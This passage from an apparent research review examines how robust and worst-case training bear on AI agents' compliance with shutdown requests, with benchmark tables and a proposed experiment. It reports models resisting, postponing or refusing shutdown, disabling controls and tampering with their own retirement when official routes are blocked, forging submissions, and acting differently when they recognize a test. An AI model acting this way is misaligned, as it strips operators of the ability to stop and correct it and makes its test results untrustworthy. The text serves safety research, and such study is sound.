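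They illustrate the argument with a choice between two slot machines. The data covers only the first machine, which pays out half the time. A strongly penalized agent always plays that machine, while the Bayesian agent tries the second one and then commits to whichever seems better. Suppose ten plays are enough to tell the machines apart and each agent has 100 plays in total. The penalized agent wins about 50 times. If the second machine pays out 90% of the time, the Bayesian agent wins about 90 times, 40 more than the penalized agent. If it pays out 10% of the time, the Bayesian agent wins about 46 times, 4 fewer than the penalized agent.

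The results on 33 standard datasets are less one-sided. The Bayesian method, NEUBAY, had the best average score on 7 of them, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. But on the main set of 12 simulated walking and hopping datasets, it averaged 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best conservative method. On a set of maze tasks, it averaged 28.8 against 64.9.

Ni and colleagues also added penalties of different strengths to their own method, which gives a cleaner comparison.

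| Penalty strength | Average score, 12 D4RL datasets | Average score, 9 NeoRL datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

Weak penalties made little difference to the average score on the first group of datasets, and strong ones lowered the average on both groups. The effect varied widely between datasets, though, and on one hopping dataset a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. NEUBAY did worst relative to other methods on medium-quality data that covered a narrow range of behavior, ranking among the best on only 3 of 15 such datasets. A training record with very few stop requests is similarly narrow.

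NEUBAY also keeps one form of caution by ending a simulated run when its models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Its settings, like those of competing methods, were tuned using performance in the true environment, which developers can't do before deployment.

These benchmarks measure only return, so they can't settle the question for shutdown. An agent that tries an unfamiliar slot machine gives up a few wins, but one that tries an unfamiliar action on an off switch may permanently remove the operators' control. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent gives up possible reward to avoid unprecedented events of this kind. A developer might reasonably accept that tradeoff for actions that affect the switch but not for ordinary work.

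In *Fuz-RL*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) also criticize worst-case training as overly conservative and hard to compute, but they want to keep safety constraints. Their method samples disturbances of several sizes and learns how much weight to give each combination of sizes. It then combines the resulting values, emphasizing the bad ones. They report better safety and control on simulated tasks.

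The main theorem complicates the claim about conservatism. Under certain conditions on the weights, the method solves the same problem as a robust constrained MDP. It then avoids the nested optimization but is exactly as pessimistic as the approach it replaces. It can be less conservative only if the learned weights break those conditions, and then the theorem no longer guarantees worst-case safety.

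### Limiting where the pessimism applies

SPiDR-PPO suggests a way to reduce the drawbacks of worst-case training, since it is pessimistic about the safety limit but not about task return. For shutdown, a designer could maximize return under the nominal model or an average of models, and apply the worst case only to ignored requests and interference. The allowances for ordinary errors would then no longer push the agent toward short, safe jobs, and a larger radius would no longer make it value avoiding shutdown more. The agent would still have the nominal incentive to avoid shutdown, so the costs for interference would still have to cover every route to the switch.

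Another option is to add robustness after training. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds a planner that runs at every step:

1. The planner simulates several possible futures with a learned model, using the trained policy as a starting point.
2. It moves each predicted state a short distance in the direction that most reduces the agent's expected return.
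3. It ends a simulation early if its learned models disagree too much.
4. It chooses the action with the best result in these pessimistic simulations.

Developers can then set or change the radius after training. In tests on a hopping robot and a simple robot arm, *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* found smaller losses when the robots' physical properties changed. Radii between 0.045 and 0.075 worked well for the hopping robot, but performance fell at 0.12. Without the third step, the planner did worse on the robot arm than the unmodified policy.

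The planner took between 0.09 and 0.15 seconds to make each decision for the hopping robot, depending on the hardware. In Chen and colleagues' version of that task, the robot acts every 0.008 seconds, so the planner would be too slow to control it in real time, though a coding agent could more easily wait that long.

However, the method could undo shutdown training. The added planner replaces the trained policy's action with the one that scores best in its pessimistic simulations, and in these environments the end of an episode is valued at 0. If the model represents shutdown the same way, the planner could favor actions that avoid it, even if the policy learned to comply. A designer would have to keep the planner from overriding the policy's response to a stop request or choosing actions that interfere with the request.

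### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to train an agent against a Wasserstein or rectangular set and then measure whether it complies with shutdown. The robustness benchmarks have no off switch, and the shutdown experiments don't use these sets. The gridworld experiments on minimax regret come close, but they tested conflicts between goals such as reaching cheese and reaching a corner of the maze, not conflicts over shutdown.

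A direct test could start small:

1. Build an environment with a task, several kinds of stop request, and a switch that the agent can disable at a cost. Keep it small enough for robust value iteration to find the exact worst-case policy.
2. Train agents with the same base algorithm, reward and amount of computation. Some should train only in the original environment, some with domain randomization, and others against a rectangular total variation set, a Wasserstein ball or an adversary that seeks regret.
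3. Train each kind of agent both with and without a constraint on ignored requests and interference.
4. Fix every radius before testing any agent in a deployment environment.
5. Freeze the policies and test them inside the set, just outside it and far outside it. Vary the request channel, the timing and the cost of disabling the switch, first separately and then together.
6. Record ignored requests, interference and task return separately for each environment, including interference in runs where no request arrives.

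Using the same base algorithm matters because much of the apparent benefit of some methods in Chen and colleagues' results came from the base algorithm. Training with and without the constraint would show whether any improvement comes from the ambiguity set or from telling the agent to comply. The drawer test can't separate these two effects. The experiment also needs to include domain randomization, because worst-case training is worth the extra effort only if it does better than simply varying the training environments.

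In the earlier button example, a press has a nominal probability of 0.05 and disabling the button carries a penalty of 0.1. The theory predicts that an agent without a constraint that maximizes its worst-case return will leave the button alone when the radius is below 0.05 and disable it when the radius is above that, provided that the adversary can't make the attempt to disable it fail. If the exact policies follow this pattern and the trained ones don't, the difference comes from training. If the constrained agents comply everywhere inside the set but fail just outside it, the main problem is the choice of set.

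The test would also need more runs than robotics benchmarks usually include. As with the sample of workplaces, showing with 95% confidence that a policy ignores at most 1% of requests in one environment takes 299 runs that each include a request, with no failures. With only 20 runs, the number Chen and colleagues used for each seed and setting in their main tests, a perfect record would rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

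## What is known about shutdown in language-model agents when settings change?

The nearest existing evidence comes from tests of language models trained in the usual way, run in varied settings. Biyani and colleagues' ShutdownMod test inserts stop requests into recorded work sessions. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or first check the request's cryptographic signature. The recordings come from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs in software projects) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and a coding agent.

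There were 63,000 planned tests across the seven models. The six requests were a plain order to stop, an emergency halt from an overseer, a production incident, a scheduled shutdown, a canceled task and a warning that the token budget was running out. The table shows how often each model postponed, refused or kept working.

| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Highest rate for one request in one source |
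|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% | 27.5% (incident, Terminal-Bench) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% | 11.0% (scheduled, Terminal-Bench) |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% | 11.3% (scheduled, Terminal-Bench) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.9% (scheduled, Terminal-Bench) |
| Grok 4.6 | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 2.2% (scheduled, Terminal-Bench) |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% | 0.8% (budget, Terminal-Bench) |
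| Fable 5 | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% (incident or cancellation, SWE-bench) |

No model complied every time. If each combination of request and source counts as a separate environment in 𝒟, with a tolerance of 1%, only GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 pass. Grok fails even though it averages 0.4% or less on every source. Even the passes are uncertain, because the roughly 500 responses behind each figure come from only 50 recordings.

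The rates also exclude responses that neither stopped nor continued the task, such as empty or malformed replies. On Terminal-Bench, these made up 20.0% of DeepSeek's responses, 14.4% of Qwen's and 6.1% of Fable 5's, and DeepSeek definitely stopped in only 71.5% of cases.

### The same request in different settings

Qwen failed to comply with the production incident notice in 27.5% of cases on Terminal-Bench but only 0.4% on SWE-bench. Across all models, the canceled task led to the fewest failures in every source, but the budget warning led to the most on SWE-bench, the scheduled shutdown on Terminal-Bench and the plain order to stop on SWE-chat.

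The models' stated reasons for not complying also differed. On Terminal-Bench, 71% of non-compliant responses to the incident notice described it as suspicious, while 48% of non-compliant responses to the scheduled shutdown prioritized the task. Better verification might help with the incident notice, but it would do little when a model treats the request as genuine and continues anyway.

Some of the failures look like confusion about the controls. In 46% of the non-compliant responses to the plain order on SWE-chat, the model accepted the order in words but then chose the command for postponing. Nearly all the failures on that order came from Qwen, so Qwen's failure rate of 18.2% probably overstates how often it meant to keep working.

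Progress through the task has no uniform effect either. On SWE-chat, the overall failure rate stayed between 1.2% and 1.5% from early to late in the session, while DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.1% to 3.0% and Qwen's fell from 6.3% to 4.4%. Qwen's rate fell much more on Terminal-Bench, mainly because it called fewer late requests suspicious.

The three sources use different interfaces and scoring rules, so the differences in their results don't come from the tasks alone. For a developer, though, the interface is part of the setting, and a company that deploys the agent may well change it.

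### Why models keep working

An earlier experiment found far more resistance to shutdown. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave 13 models a series of math problems. Partway through, the models received a warning that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

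Adding an instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 2% of runs for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs.

Some commentators took the results as a sign of a will to survive. According to ScienceAlert, Palisade attributes them to a drive to complete the assigned task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) attributes them to unclear instructions, since the user had asked for both the answers and the shutdown without saying which took priority.

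The DeepMind researchers rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything other than immediately asking for the next problem as non-compliance:

- With no advance warning, Gemini complied in 7% of runs.
- With an instruction to allow shutdown, it complied in 84%.
- With an instruction that shutdown came before everything else and that the model should keep asking for problems, it complied in all 1,000 runs.
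- It also complied in all 1,000 runs when the message added that a newer model would replace it.

With the clearest instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs each. All three models complied every time when the shutdown message came after they had submitted their answers. This is evidence against a strong drive for self-preservation, because such a drive should not depend on whether the math is finished.

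It doesn't separate ambiguity from a drive to finish the task, because both disappear when the task is done. One commenter on the post argued that a model may well reason that staying on helps with its task but give more weight to a clear order. On that view, better instructions override the incentive to stay on without removing it, and it could reappear in ways the instructions don't cover. One of the researchers replied that a model could reason this way about a single task without having any general drive to preserve itself.

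ShutdownMod doesn't settle the dispute. Its instructions explain how to stop, but they also list postponing and refusing as available commands and never rank shutdown above the task. If a model verifies the request and then finishes its work, the cause may be a strong preference for finishing or a reading of the instructions that allows postponing.

Thorstad accepts Schlatter and colleagues' work as some evidence that some current models sometimes resist shutdown. But he finds it weak evidence that future models will resist when their actions would be catastrophic. It was a single study of one task that involved no serious harm, most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions removed the resistance in DeepMind's version of the test.

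Whichever explanation is right, the ambiguity set has to include instructions that leave the priority unclear. The 1,000 compliant runs put the failure rate below about 0.3%, but only for one prompt in one environment. In a small replication of the Palisade test, BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* found that o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, even though its instructions told it to allow shutdown with the task unfinished. Companies that deploy agents write their own instructions, which may not mention shutdown.

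### When the official route is blocked

ShutdownMod tests how a model responds to a request, not whether it interferes beforehand. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-style tasks in a sandbox, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the shortcut disables controls that are about to end a costly training run. In another, it tampers with the process that will retire the agent's virtual machine. The prompts never point out the shortcut, and in most versions of the tasks the rules forbid it.

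The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the number of runs with a shortcut from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210. Telling the models that success was critical had no effect. When the rules permitted the shortcut, the models took it less often if it didn't help with the task.

These figures aren't a rate of shutdown resistance. In the virtual machine task, forged submissions also count as shortcuts, and a later review found three apparent scoring errors. The training-run task contributed few cases.

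The effect of blocking still matters for worst-case training because an adversary that lowers return would often block the official procedure, and these models were most likely to break the rules when it was blocked. Training in those situations could teach an agent to report the obstacle if the reward penalizes breaking the rules heavily enough.

A small follow-up with the two Gemini models suggests a remedy. On the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the models took a shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. That fell to 4 of 18 when they could complete the task by recording the obstacle. A reminder to report obstacles worked just as well, as did a specific rule in the prompt. Developers of coding agents could similarly accept "stopped on request, work unfinished" as a successful result.

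### An ambiguity set for conversations

For a language model, the nominal model could be the distribution of conversations in its training data. An ambiguity set around it would contain other distributions, with different prompts, tools or users. Researchers have built such sets for preference training, in which a model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a reference model as the baseline.

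Most of this work studies shifts in what people want. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) considers users whose location or background differs from those of the people in the training data. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) also considers changes in the task and preferences that drift over time. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces versions of DPO that use Wasserstein and KL balls. When the evaluation rewards differed from the training rewards, standard DPO got worse, and both robust versions outperformed it.

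Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, use a rectangular set with a separate Wasserstein radius for each of three kinds of shift:

1. The adversary changes the shares of different user groups. All groups are equally far apart, so this is a total variation ball.
2. Within each group, it changes the prompts by moving their embeddings.
3. For each prompt and pair of answers, it flips some of the labels that say which answer people preferred.

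They report results as good as or better than those of standard DPO and earlier robust versions under several kinds of shift.

ShutdownMod's figures show how much an adversary can raise the failure rate by changing the groups' shares. Suppose the six requests are the groups and start with equal shares, which gives Qwen an average failure rate of 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can raise that average to 14.2% by moving a tenth of the total share from the canceled task, where Qwen fails 2.3% of the time, to the incident notice, where it fails 27.5% of the time. No radius can raise the average above 27.5%, but Qwen's rate was 47.5% when Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check. An adversary that only changes shares can't produce that setting, because none of the groups contains it.

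An ambiguity set that allows embeddings to move can include new prompts. But as with the stability bound for embeddings, a small movement may not match a realistic change in wording, and a realistic change may require a large movement. The set also keeps the candidate answers fixed. A new tool matters only if the prompt describes it, and the adversary's changes never include the results of using it.

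Flipping labels could even weaken compliance. Let m be the margin by which the model favors the preferred answer, here "stop" over "continue". The ordinary DPO loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which keeps falling as m grows. If the adversary can flip a share ρ of the labels, the worst-case loss for positive m becomes

log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + ρm

This loss is lowest at a margin of m = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), or about 2.9 for ρ = 0.05, so training does not strengthen the preference for stopping beyond that point. The effect on behavior depends on β, the DPO setting that converts changes in the model's odds into the margin. With β = 1, the odds of stopping over continuing can rise only 19-fold, so a reference model that favored neither would still continue 5% of the time. With β = 0.1, they can rise about six-trillion-fold, and the limit hardly matters. Jian and Yang allow a different radius for each group, so a designer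 could put shutdown comparisons in their own group and forbid flips in it.

Jian and Yang also prove a bound on the learning error that shrinks with the fourth root of the smallest group's size. Halving the bound takes 16 times as much data from that group, which could well be the group with shutdown requests. Like other sampling bounds, it doesn't cover a deployment outside the ambiguity set.

Other methods build the set from the model's own answers. In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) divide each answer into stretches of text and give more weight to those with a high training loss. Adding this step raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on a set of harder math problems and by up to 2.7 points on a coding test, but made training take about 17% longer.

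The coding result is weak evidence for robust training in particular, because ordinary fine-tuning on examples did equally well on that test. If no prompt contains a stop request, there are no responses to stop requests for the method to give more weight. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the general point that "robustness to represented shifts is not universal alignment". None of these papers reports a test of shutdown.

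### Training a model not to care how long it runs

The best evidence that shutdown training can carry over to new settings comes from a method that uses no ambiguity set and aims to give agents the same-length preferences Thornley proposed. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) introduced the method's reward in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* and tested it on simple agents in gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues extended the tests to neural networks and language models in *Towards shutdownable agents*.

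The agent plays the same small environment many times and can choose between a short run and a long one. The reward for collecting a coin of value c in round i is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is between 0 and 1, a is the number of times the agent has already chosen this run length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer runs. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, if an agent chose "long" in the first two rounds, its third-round reward is multiplied by 0.9 if it chooses "long" again and by 1.11 if it chooses "short". The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as it can.

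The first version of *Towards shutdownable agents* describes gridworld tests in which agents trained on 976 layouts and then faced 200 held-out ones. On the held-out layouts, the agents still varied how long they ran, though less evenly than the ideal. They also collected 11% to 18% more of what was available for their chosen run length than agents trained with an ordinary reward.

For language models, the training prompts described a choice between short and long runs, with a good and a bad option for each length. On new kinds of tasks, the small model Qwen3-8B chose long runs 99.5% of the time before this training and 49% afterward. Llama-3.1-8B went from 79% to 50%. Both models almost never picked a bad option.

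A harder test gave the model a kind of choice not included in its training. The model could make an early shutdown less likely, which raised its expected score but lowered its score for every run length. A model with the intended preferences would decline to do this.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 62% | 59% |
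| Qwen, after training | 30% | 1% |
| Llama, before training | 42% | 53% |
| Llama, after training | 23% | 0% |

This favors Thorstad's side of the dispute with Krakovna and Kramar, since what the models learned about shutdown affected choices they had never been trained on. But the remaining probabilities of influencing shutdown are far above a 1% tolerance. A model that always takes its most likely option would rarely influence its shutdown, while one that samples its answers would do so in roughly a quarter of these cases. Over ten independent choices of this kind, Llama would have a 93% chance of influencing its shutdown at least once.

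The models also differed on control prompts in which influencing shutdown improved their score for every run length. Qwen was willing to influence shutdown, as the theory predicts, but Llama became reluctant, which suggests that it had learned a broader aversion to doing so. That might be safer, but it isn't the preference the training was meant to instill. All of these prompts were multiple-choice questions about shutdown, so the models had no real switch to interfere with.

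### Tests that a model recognizes

A model that can tell tests from real use might comply only in tests. Suppose it recognizes 90% of test cases and always complies in those, but ignores 10% of the shutdown requests it believes are real. Its measured failure rate would be 1%. In deployment, where it believes almost every request is real, the rate would be close to 10%.

Biyani and colleagues measured how recognizable their tests were by asking two other language models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The estimates averaged 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench. For SWE-chat, the average rose from 0.43 before the shutdown exchange to 0.79 after it, so the exchange made the sessions look much more like tests. Requests later in a session raised less suspicion.

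The same judges gave real deployment transcripts an average score of 0.81, so by this measure the SWE-chat tests looked about as real as actual use. But the judges are only stand-ins for the tested models, which may detect different cues.

Models' written comments about being tested are hard to interpret. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear mentions of a test in only 11 of 1,680 runs. The model took no shortcut in ten of those 11, and one Gemini transcript contains the line "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it.

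Suspicion of being tested doesn't always increase compliance. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the question of whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge appeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in 33% of the cases where it failed to comply. When instructed to allow shutdown, the model failed less often, but the question appeared in 89% of those failures. Some of them may have occurred because the model treated finding a way around the shutdown as part of the task. A high failure rate in an obvious test can therefore be as misleading as a low one.

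Worst-case training needs an ambiguity set that includes episodes the model treats as real. If the model fails mainly in those episodes, an adversary that searches for failures will select them from the set even if they are rare. Developers can add newly recorded work sessions to the set as the agent's real work changes.
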